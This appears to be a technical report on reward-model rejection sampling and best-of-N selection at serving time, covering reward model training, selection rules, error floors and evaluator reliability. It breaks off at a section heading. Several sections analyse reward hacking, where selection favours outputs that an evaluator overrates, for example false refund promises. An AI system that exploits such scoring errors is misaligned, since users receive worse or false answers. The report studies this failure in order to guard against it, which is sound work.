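# Rejection sampling with a reward model at serving time: how generator-evaluator pipelines work, what they cost and whether they help

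## How a generator and an evaluator work together at serving time

A generator-evaluator pipeline uses two machine-learning models to produce text for a product. The generator is a language model that writes one or more candidate outputs. The evaluator scores or judges those candidates before the user sees anything, and a selection rule determines what to show based on the scores. Companies use these pipelines in products such as notification emails, companion chatbots and customer-support assistants. The evaluator is very often a reward model, which developers train on human preferences or user behaviour to give a numerical score to an output in its context. Researchers mostly call the procedure rejection sampling or best-of-N.

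A company may pair a generator with an evaluator to get text that scores higher, for instance because the score predicts clicks, or to keep bad text away from users. A pipeline can be good at raising scores and still block very little bad text, and much of that difference comes from the selection rule rather than the evaluator.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant whether opened headphones can be returned. The system assembles a prompt from the question, the earlier conversation and the shop's instructions, and the generator writes three answers to it. The answers differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system draws from those probabilities at random. Without that randomness, the three answers would be much the same. Developers can also get variety by changing the prompt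 between draws or by adding a candidate that no language model wrote, such as a template.

Suppose the generator produces a warm reply promising a refund within 60 days, a plainer one promising a refund within 30 days with the receipt, and a vague one that tells the customer to look at the website. The shop's limit is 30 days.

The evaluator reads each candidate together with the prompt, because a reply like "yes, within 30 days" can answer one question but not another. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model computes a single score from its internal state at the last token. It therefore needs a finished candidate, and the system has to hold the text back until the score is ready, which delays the response.

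Suppose the 60-day reply scores 2.1, the 30-day reply 1.3 and the vague one −0.4. The selection rule uses these scores to decide whether to serve a candidate, draw another from the generator, or serve a fallback, which is a safe default such as a template, a refusal or a handover to a human agent. Engineers also want a fallback because calls to a generator sometimes fail.

### How developers train a reward model

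Most reward models learn from comparisons. People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and picks one. A company with enough traffic can instead infer the choice from user behaviour, such as which of two versions drew more clicks. Annotators can produce more comparisons in the same time by ranking several outputs at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

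The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs one number. In Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, the internal state at a given token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer amounts to a weighted sum of them.

Let r_a and r_b be the scores that the model gives to outputs a and b for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts them into the probability that a judge picks a:

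P(a beats b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_a) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))), the logistic function of the gap between the scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when r_a is 2 points higher than r_b.

Training then looks for parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means making the following loss small:

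loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen output scores 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the chosen output scores 2 points below. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over a batch of pairs, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect. Lambert reports that developers commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

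The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The shift can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare outputs for the same prompt. A score of 1.3 may therefore belong to an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. The scores can still be used to pick the best of three replies to a prompt, but they are unreliable for deciding whether any of those replies is good enough.

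*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) suggests that if people's preferences can only be observed through comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the ordering. Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds, large reward gaps are hard to measure. Under that model, an output that trails by 5 points should win about one comparison in 150, and an output that trails by 10 points about one in 22,000, so telling the two cases apart takes a very large number of comparisons.

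There are ways to give the score an anchor. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the question that annotators answer: besides picking an output, they may reject everything on offer. Rejection gets a fixed score of zero, and the probability of choosing output i becomes

P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

where J is the number of outputs on offer and the 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejection. R_i is now the log-odds of choosing output i over rejecting the lot. A score above zero means that the model expects a typical annotator to find the output acceptable for that prompt, and the standard can be stricter for a factual question than for a request for a poem. The ingredient was lying around already. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier public dataset, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its makers used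 the label only to throw such pairs out. Rho and Lee tested their version with simulated annotators (a sentiment classifier plus random noise, choosing among continuations of film reviews), so their experiment leaves open how consistent a bar real people would supply.

Developers can also train an evaluator on outputs labelled individually, as correct or incorrect, or as allowed or forbidden, instead of on comparisons. Outcome reward models, used mainly for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, learn from correctness labels and output a probability that an answer is right. A team with no labelled data can prompt an existing language model to judge the candidates, giving it written criteria and the user's question.

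### Pointwise and pairwise scoring

A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs, but at serving time it scores each candidate separately. This is called pointwise scoring. Scoring m candidates takes m calls, which can run in parallel, and the pipeline selects the candidate with the highest score. A language model can also score candidates this way without a special scoring layer. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluator for email subject lines at the social network Nextdoor. The evaluator is a language model trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a subject line is good, and the score is the log-probability it assigns to "yes".

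A pairwise evaluator takes the prompt and two candidates and outputs which candidate is better. Comparing candidates side by side is an advantage, but the evaluator gives no score that a system could store or reuse, and finding a winner takes a tournament. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so m candidates need m − 1 comparisons in any order, or seven for eight candidates.

The order of comparisons affects speed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the simplest procedure, which is to shuffle the candidates, compare the current best with the next in line, keep the winner and repeat until none are left. With eight candidates, this takes seven comparisons that have to run one after another. A knockout bracket, which *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses for best-of-N, runs four comparisons at once, then two, then one, so it finishes in three rounds. The same paper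 also describes a round-robin, which compares every candidate with every other. This takes 28 comparisons for eight candidates and produces a full rating of all of them, which a system that serves one answer rarely needs.

Unlike pointwise scores, pairwise judgements can also form a cycle. An evaluator may rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that the winner depends on how the candidates are paired. It may also favour whichever candidate comes first in its input, which is why developers shuffle the order of each pair in training. *Reward Reasoning Model* samples the evaluator several times on each pair and takes a majority vote, which makes the outcome steadier but multiplies the number of calls.

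A pairwise evaluator can produce pointwise scores. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares each candidate with one fixed baseline text, gives the baseline a score of zero, and uses the candidate's log-odds of winning as its score. A candidate with an 88% chance of beating the baseline scores about 2. The paper uses a random draw from the generator as the baseline, but a product team could use its existing default text instead. The score would then measure how much better the new text is than what users would otherwise have received.

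### Four selection rules

Best-of-N draws N candidates and serves the one with the highest score. In the shop's case, N is 3 and the customer gets the 60-day reply, which scored 2.1 but is false. The reward model scored the reply highly for its tone, and best-of-N chooses using only the scores.

Threshold rejection serves a candidate only if its score passes a fixed bar, and otherwise draws again or falls back. Suppose the bar is 1.0 and the generator writes one reply at a time. If the vague reply comes first, it scores −0.4 and fails, so the system draws again. If the 30-day reply comes next, it scores 1.3 and is served, and the generator never writes the false 60-day reply. If the 60-day reply had come before the 30-day one, the customer would have received it instead. An output classifier, which labels text as allowed or not allowed without ranking it, is the simplest version of this rule.

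Threshold rejection is easy to combine with ranking. Rho and Lee split a budget of, for example, 32 candidates into two batches of 16, and draw the second batch only if the best candidate in the first falls below the threshold. For cautious uses, they also raise the threshold as candidates accumulate, from 0.26 at 4 candidates to 0.75 at 32, because a larger pool makes it more likely that a poor candidate will score high by luck.

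In filter-then-rank, a filter first removes every candidate with a disqualifying fault, and a ranking score then picks among the rest. If the shop checks each reply against its written returns policy, the filter removes the 60-day reply despite its score of 2.1, and the 30-day reply beats the vague one. Separating the steps means a high ranking score can't make up for a failed check, as it could if the system added the two judgements into a single score.

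With a veto in favour of a trusted default, the system uses text that the company already considers safe unless the evaluator scores the generated candidate higher. If the shop's stock sentence with a link to the returns page scores 0.9 and the generator writes only the vague reply, the customer receives the stock sentence. Nextdoor's email system works this way, with the opening words of a neighbour's post as the default subject line.

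The rules give different results when every candidate is poor. For example, three new candidates might score −0.9, −1.4 and −2.2, with the same threshold and default as before.

| Rule | What the user receives | Can the rule turn down everything the generator wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The candidate at −0.9 | No |
| Threshold rejection | Nothing yet: the system draws again, then serves the fallback | Yes |
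| Filter then rank | The fallback if all three fail the filter, otherwise the best survivor, however poor | Only for faults that the filter checks |
| Veto | The stock sentence | Yes |

Best-of-N always returns one of the generator's candidates, so when all of them are poor, it returns what Rho and Lee call the "least bad" option. Under this rule the evaluator can select for quality, but it cannot act as a safeguard, however accurate it is, because it cannot reject every candidate. Threshold rejection and filter-then-rank can both return nothing. A veto always returns something, but that may be text the generator did not write, which lets the evaluator act as a safeguard.

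When the budget runs out without an acceptable candidate, the procedure that Rho and Lee propose can either abstain or return the best candidate so far. A team that chooses the second option, perhaps because an empty reply looks like a malfunction, loses the safeguard of refusal on hard prompts, where the procedure becomes plain best-of-N. Even a procedure that can abstain is only as reliable as the evaluator's scores. The evaluator will accept some bad outputs (false accepts) and reject some good ones (false rejects), at rates that depend on the acceptance threshold.

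### Where the name comes from

Rejection sampling is a statistical method for drawing from one probability distribution when only another is easy to draw from. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the method to von Neumann in 1951 and describes how it works. Let p be the distribution that is easy to sample, q the target, and M a number at least as large as q/p everywhere. The sampler draws x from p, accepts it with probability q(x) / (M p(x)), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted draws follow q exactly.

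Suppose a generator writes formal replies 80% of the time and friendly ones 20% of the time, and the target is an even split. The ratio q/p is 0.625 for formal replies and 2.5 for friendly ones, so M is 2.5. The procedure accepts every friendly reply and a quarter of the formal ones. Out of 100 draws, it keeps about 20 of each kind and discards 60.

Unlike classical rejection sampling, best-of-N has no target distribution and no random acceptance step. It serves the draw that the reward model scores highest. If one in five of the generator's replies is friendly and the reward model scores friendly replies even slightly higher, best-of-10 serves a friendly reply whenever the ten draws include one, which is 89% of the time. Many papers still call best-of-N "rejection sampling", as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes. The name fits threshold rejection better, because that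 is the classical method with an acceptance probability of either one or zero. Its target is the generator's own distribution with all replies below the threshold removed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues show how rejection sampling is related to best-of-N. Their target distribution favours high-scoring outputs without excluding the rest. To sample from it, they accept a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. A smaller β means relying more on the reward model. A candidate one point below the top has a 37% chance of acceptance at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5, the value in most of their experiments. As β approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N, which keeps only the top candidate. Liu and colleagues object that best-of-N assumes the reward model is always right, and they recommend a larger β when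 the reward model is less reliable.

Rejection sampling is also used in training. Developers sample several outputs for each prompt in a large collection, keep the ones with the highest scores, and fine-tune the generator on them. Meta used this kind of selection for Llama 2, and Anthropic used it for an early assistant. The extra sampling happens once, during training, and the finished model can then answer with a single sample and no evaluator. Selection at serving time, the subject of this report, leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and instead samples and scores outputs during each request. This takes more computation per request, but it lets the system withhold a particular output from a particular user. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, where customers pay for extra computation on each query.

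## What selection can and cannot achieve in theory

An evaluator can only choose among the texts the generator has written, so selection has limits even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. Real evaluators also make mistakes, which limit threshold rejection and best-of-N in different ways.

### With a perfect evaluator

Let p be the probability that the generator writes a bad output for a given prompt, and assume the draws are independent. The probability that all N candidates are bad is then p^N, and otherwise a perfect evaluator finds a good one. At p = 50%, the chance that every candidate is bad is 6.3% after four draws and about one in 65,000 after 16. At p = 95%, the chance is still 81% after four draws and 44% after 16, and it takes 90 draws to bring it below 1%.

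The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average p overestimates success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, solves these problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

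Best-of-N can also improve on outputs that are already acceptable. A common measure of this is the win rate, the share of cases in which the selected output scores higher than a fresh single draw from the same generator. The N candidates and the fresh draw are all equally likely to have the top score because they come from the same generator. The fresh draw has the top score with probability 1/(N + 1), so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16.

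Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on best-of-N's win rate against a fresh draw. Ties can keep the win rate below that bound. If a generator writes only two texts, each half the time, best-of-N with many draws almost always serves the better one, but the fresh draw is the same text half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate never rises above 75%.

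Each additional draw also adds less as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models true quality as normally distributed and shows that the best of N draws improves only about as fast as the square root of 2 log N, whatever the selection method. On average, the best of four draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the generator's mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above.

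The win-rate formula doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. If an evaluator gave every text a random score, the text it selected would still win 94% of the time at N = 16, as long as the same scores decided the winner. A high win rate under the reward model used for selection is therefore no evidence that users got better text.

### How far best-of-N moves the output distribution

Selection makes some outputs more common and others rarer. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this shift. For each output that best-of-N serves, take its probability under best-of-N, divide by its probability under the generator alone, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs served. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats. For best-of-N,

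KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The bound is 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 1.84 nats at N = 16. A typical served output is therefore at most about 1.9 (e^0.64) times as likely under best-of-4 as under the generator alone, and at most about 6.3 (e^1.84) times as likely under best-of-16.

| N | Chance that all N are bad, p = 50% | Chance that all N are bad, p = 95% | Highest possible win rate | Highest possible KL |
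|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0 nats |
| 4 | 6.3% | 81% | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 44% | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | Practically zero | 3.8% | 98% | 3.17 nats |

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. For the generator that writes only two texts, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as with long replies. It is loose when the generator has few likely answers, as with the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

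A small divergence suggests that the generator's other abilities largely survive the selection. Best-of-N also makes any given text at most N times as likely, because it can only serve a text that appears among the N draws. If the generator writes a certain harmful reply once in a million draws, best-of-16 serves it at most 16 times in a million requests, however high its score.

Threshold rejection shifts the distribution further than best-of-N for the same average number of draws. If a share w of the generator's outputs passes the threshold, the system needs 1/w draws on average, the divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. If one output in four passes, the system needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4, but the divergence is 1.39 nats instead of at most 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conclude that threshold rejection raises the score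 more than best-of-N for the same amount of computation, but less for the same shift away from the generator.

### The error floor of threshold rejection

Now suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

bad share = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

If 5% of the generator's outputs are bad, 0.58% of the accepted outputs are bad. That share rises to 10% if 50% of the generator's outputs are bad, and to 68% if 95% are.

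A bad output is one-ninth as likely to pass as a good one, so selection divides the odds of a bad output by nine. Odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 171, even odds become 1 to 9, and odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 9. The evaluator is equally accurate in all three cases, and the results differ only because the generator produced different shares of bad outputs. To get the bad share down to 1% on the hardest of these prompts, an evaluator that still accepted 90% of good outputs could accept only about one bad output in 2,000.

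Drawing again does not lower this floor. Each draw is accepted and good, accepted and bad, or rejected. After a rejection, the next draw has the same three probabilities as the last, so the ratio of bad to good among accepted outputs is the same on the tenth draw as on the first. Iyengar gives the exact formula. If a is the probability that a draw is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, the user gets a good output with probability

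(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are good, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one of N draws passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

More draws therefore mean fewer fallbacks. If the fallback is safe, this can leave users worse off, as in the case where 95% of the generator's outputs are bad:

| Draws allowed | User gets a bad output | User gets a good output | User gets the fallback |
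|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 4 | 31% | 15% | 55% |
| 16 | 62% | 29% | 9% |

With one draw, the system mostly serves the fallback, and fewer than one user in ten gets a bad output. With 16 draws, most users get a bad output, because every extra acceptance replaces a fallback with an output that is about twice as likely to be bad as good. The safeguard is thus weakest on prompts where the generator is usually wrong, and allowing more redraws weakens it further. By contrast, on a prompt where 5% of outputs are bad, going from one draw to 16 only raises the chance of a bad output from 0.50% to 0.58%.

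Redrawing can also raise the share of bad outputs that users receive when a product handles both easy and hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 5% of outputs bad, and half are hard, with 95% bad. With one draw, 10% of the generated texts that users receive are bad. With 16 draws, 33% are, because easy prompts usually produce an accepted output on the first draw, so nearly all the additional acceptances come from hard prompts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, and gives the same explanation. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports more false accepts on harder mathematics benchmarks.

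The floor also limits how far repeated attempts can make up for a cheap generator's weakness. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the unit tests, weaker models had a higher share of wrong ones. Several of these models would be less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, was with a single attempt.

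A stronger generator's mistakes are more likely to pass the tests, however. On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The stronger model's accepted programs are still more reliable because it writes so few wrong ones. Since the evaluator's error rates depend on the generator, a team that changes its generator needs to measure them again.

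### What independence means here

The derivation assumes that errors are independent across draws, so each draw has the same chance of being bad and accepted, whatever happened before. This is reasonable for a single prompt if the generator starts afresh each time and the evaluator judges each candidate separately. The formula no longer applies if the system changes the prompt after a rejection, for instance by telling the generator what was wrong, because that could make the next draw better or worse.

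The calculation also uses the same false-accept rate for every prompt, which is often unrealistic. If the generator keeps making the same mistake on a prompt and the evaluator cannot detect it, the false-accept rate for that prompt may be close to 100%, and acceptance then provides almost no evidence of quality.

Checking the same candidate several times, unlike drawing a new one, can in principle lower the floor. If three evaluators with the error rates above made independent mistakes and the majority decided, they would accept 97.2% of good outputs and 2.8% of bad ones. On the hardest prompts, the share of accepted outputs that are bad would fall from 68% to 35%.

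In practice, evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the extra calls slightly worsened the pooled odds that an accepted answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the odds. Extra judges help only when their errors differ enough, and a team has to test that on its own outputs.

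### Best-of-N with an imperfect evaluator

Best-of-N has no acceptance threshold, so its errors depend on which kind of output gets the highest scores. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compare the top-scoring correct answer with the top-scoring wrong one. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest of N draws from a group lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above that group's mean when N is large. The top score therefore rises faster with N in the group whose scores are more spread out.

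Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Going from one draw to two then helps, because a correct answer usually beats a wrong one in a direct comparison. With enough draws, though, some wrong answer gets an extreme score and wins, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The crossover comes at around

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

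where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide to scale, but it shows that a modest difference in the evaluator's errors can decide whether 16 candidates are safe or far too many.

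If the correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. Yano and colleagues show that the error then shrinks roughly as a power of N, which is slower than with a perfect evaluator, whose error, p^N, shrinks exponentially.

### Is best-of-N the best way to select?

Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on the measure of success. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is suboptimal under one measure, while *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block) proves that it is optimal under another when N is properly tuned.

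Huang and colleagues measure expected true reward, the average quality of the replies the system serves. They assume that the evaluator's scores are close to the true rewards on the generator's typical outputs, with a root-mean-square error of ε. They also assume that the generator has reasonable coverage, meaning that it is not too unlikely to write what an ideal system would write. Coverage is measured by a coefficient, and a higher coefficient means worse coverage. If the ideal system served only good replies, and the generator wrote good replies 5% of the time and in the same proportions as the ideal system, the coefficient would be 1/0.05, or 20.

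Under these assumptions, best-of-N falls short of the ideal system for two reasons. It may fail to draw a good candidate, and this part of the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. It may also pick a candidate that the evaluator overrates, and this part can grow like ε√N, an effect called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Suppose, for example, that one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score of all. The average error is tiny, and a single draw almost never produces that output, but best-of-100 serves it 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 serves it 63% of the time.

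With the best choice of N, best-of-N has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. Leaving out constants and coverage, an error of ε = 0.001 gives a worst-case shortfall of 0.01 under best-of-N and 0.001 under the better method. Under a stricter assumption called uniform coverage, which limits how much more likely the ideal system is than the generator to write any single output, tuned best-of-N matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. However, Huang and colleagues expect the uniform coverage coefficient to be very large in most cases.

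Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, computes a cutoff from the scores of the whole batch, then draws candidates and accepts each with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The top candidate is therefore not always served. A separate setting controls how strongly the method relies on the evaluator, so an operator can increase N without quality falling below a guaranteed level.

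Sriraman and Block measure how often the selected output beats a fresh draw from the generator under the true ranking. They argue that this win rate suits reward models trained on comparisons. They assume that the evaluator rarely disagrees with the true ranking about which of two typical outputs is better. Their coverage condition concerns the share of the ideal system's output that stays out of reach when selection can make any text at most M times as likely. In the example with 5% good replies, that share is 80% at M = 4 and zero at M = 20. Under these assumptions, tuned best-of-N matches the lower bound for every possible method, up to a logarithmic factor.

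The results differ because a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse a reply is. Suppose a fresh draw always has a reward of 0.5. System A serves a reply with a reward of 0.6 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%. System B serves a reply with a reward of 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.45 in the other 40%. System A has the higher win rate against a fresh draw, 90% to 60%, but its average reward is 0.54, compared with 0.72 for system B. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare outputs with large reward errors, which hardly affect a win rate.

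The win rate is probably the right measure for a team choosing between two acceptable email subject lines. It is a poor measure of safety because a dangerous reply and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. The optimality proof therefore gives little support for using best-of-N to block rare, serious failures.

When every output is either right or wrong, raising one measure also raises the other. If the system is right with probability q and the comparison text is right with probability c, the win rate is ½ + (q − c)/2, which increases with q. In this case, tuned best-of-N is optimal on both measures.

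Both papers also find that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and serving one at random from the top N/M. With N = 160 and M = 16, the system picks randomly among the ten highest-scoring candidates. With M fixed, drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more precise without selecting ever more extreme scores. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a team can tune N.

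### Choosing N without trusting the score

Maximizing the reward model's score does not identify the right N, called N*, because the expected top score never falls as N grows. Yano and colleagues suggest estimating N* without labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the higher one as the scores of correct answers. This assumes that the evaluator scores correct answers higher on average, so it could fail on prompts where the evaluator gives wrong answers higher scores.

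*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses true outcomes instead, such as whether a user's task succeeded. Its method needs only one logged output and outcome per prompt, plus extra samples from the generator to find where the logged output ranks by score. If a share F of the generator's outputs scores lower and there are no ties, best-of-N is N × F^(N − 1) times as likely as the generator to serve that output. The method weights each logged outcome by this ratio, which at N = 4 is 2.9 for an output at the 90th percentile and 0.5 for one at the median. The weighted outcomes give an estimate of what best-of-N would have achieved, and the method combines them with a fitted model of outcomes to reduce noise.

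The estimates become less certain at large N, where a few highly ranked outputs receive most of the weight. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose computing, for each candidate N, a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw. The operator then uses the N with the highest bound, or a single draw if no bound is above zero. Given enough logged data, this rule is very likely to avoid an N that makes the average outcome worse.

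## Offline experiments on sampling more candidates

Offline experiments on best-of-N use a fixed set of prompts and need no users. Researchers generate a pool of outputs for each prompt and score every output with the evaluator. They also grade the outputs independently, for example with an answer key or human judges. For each value of N, they repeatedly draw N outputs at random from the pool and pick the one with the highest score, which shows how the score and the grade change as N grows. If the score keeps rising while the grade falls, the system is over-optimising.

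### Early experiments at OpenAI

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum. They used a reward model trained on human comparisons to select the best of 4 answers from the 760-million-parameter version, the best of 16 from the 13-billion version and the best of 64 from the 175-billion version. Human judges preferred the largest version's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, to answers by the people who had written the training examples 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

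The reward model should score a best-of-64 answer above a single new sample 98% of the time, according to the N/(N + 1) formula. People prefer the best-of-64 answer much less often than that, partly because they disagree with each other and partly because the reward model makes mistakes.

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for thousands of candidates per prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. These smaller models then selected among up to 60,000 outputs per prompt from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores kept rising with N, while the gold score rose more slowly and then levelled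 off or fell. Larger evaluators reached higher gold scores. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d (α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, that divergence is close to log N − (N − 1)/N. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d while selection is still weak, and β measures how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

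With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.64 at N = 4, 0.90 at N = 16 and 0.99 at N = 64. It peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, then falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. A team that draws 1,000 candidates instead of 150 here loses little quality but pays almost seven times as much for generation. Quality can fall much further if the evaluator's errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

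### Why the top score selects for error

Think of each score as the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error

A candidate can get a high score because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or both. The evaluator therefore tends to overrate the highest-scoring candidate more than it overrates a typical one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

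Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner of 4 draws is 0.73 above the generator's mean in quality and has an error of 0.73. With 16 draws both figures are 1.25, and with 1,000 draws both are 2.29. If the error instead has a standard deviation of 2, the winner of 16 draws has an average error of 3.16 and is only 0.79 above the mean in quality. In both cases, the winner's average quality and error increase with the number of draws.

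*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that increasing N never lowers average quality if the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed. Huge errors are then so rare that an extreme score remains good evidence of quality. If huge errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a poor output can reach an extreme score almost as easily as a good one, and average quality eventually falls back to that of a single draw. Quality can fall even further if the evaluator makes larger errors on bad outputs than on good ones.

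For example, suppose 79% of a shop assistant's replies are plain, with a quality of 5, and 20% are good, with a quality of 8. The remaining 1% contain a false promise and have a quality of 1. The evaluator scores plain and good replies correctly but gives every false promise a 10, which is 9 too high.

| N | Average score | Average quality | Chance of serving a false promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 | 5.56 | 1% |
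| 4 | 6.91 | 6.56 | 4% |
| 16 | 8.23 | 6.89 | 15% |
| 64 | 8.95 | 4.68 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.85 | 1.53 | 92% |

Going from 16 draws to 64 raises the score but makes the replies much worse. Even at N = 16, where average quality is the highest in the table, false promises are 15 times as common as with a single draw. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this fault, because the evaluator correctly ranks 94% of pairs of replies that differ in quality. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations in which quality fell, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

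The average quality V(N) of what best-of-N serves depends on how quality varies with the rank of the score:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Here u is a candidate's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and Q(u) is the average quality of candidates at that percentile. As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the highest percentiles, and at N = 64 almost half of the served outputs come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues show that V(N) can decline only if Q(u) does, meaning that somewhere in the ranking higher-scored candidates are worse on average. A team can look for this by having people grade the highest-scored candidates, which is a better use of labels than grading a random sample.

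### School mathematics with two evaluators

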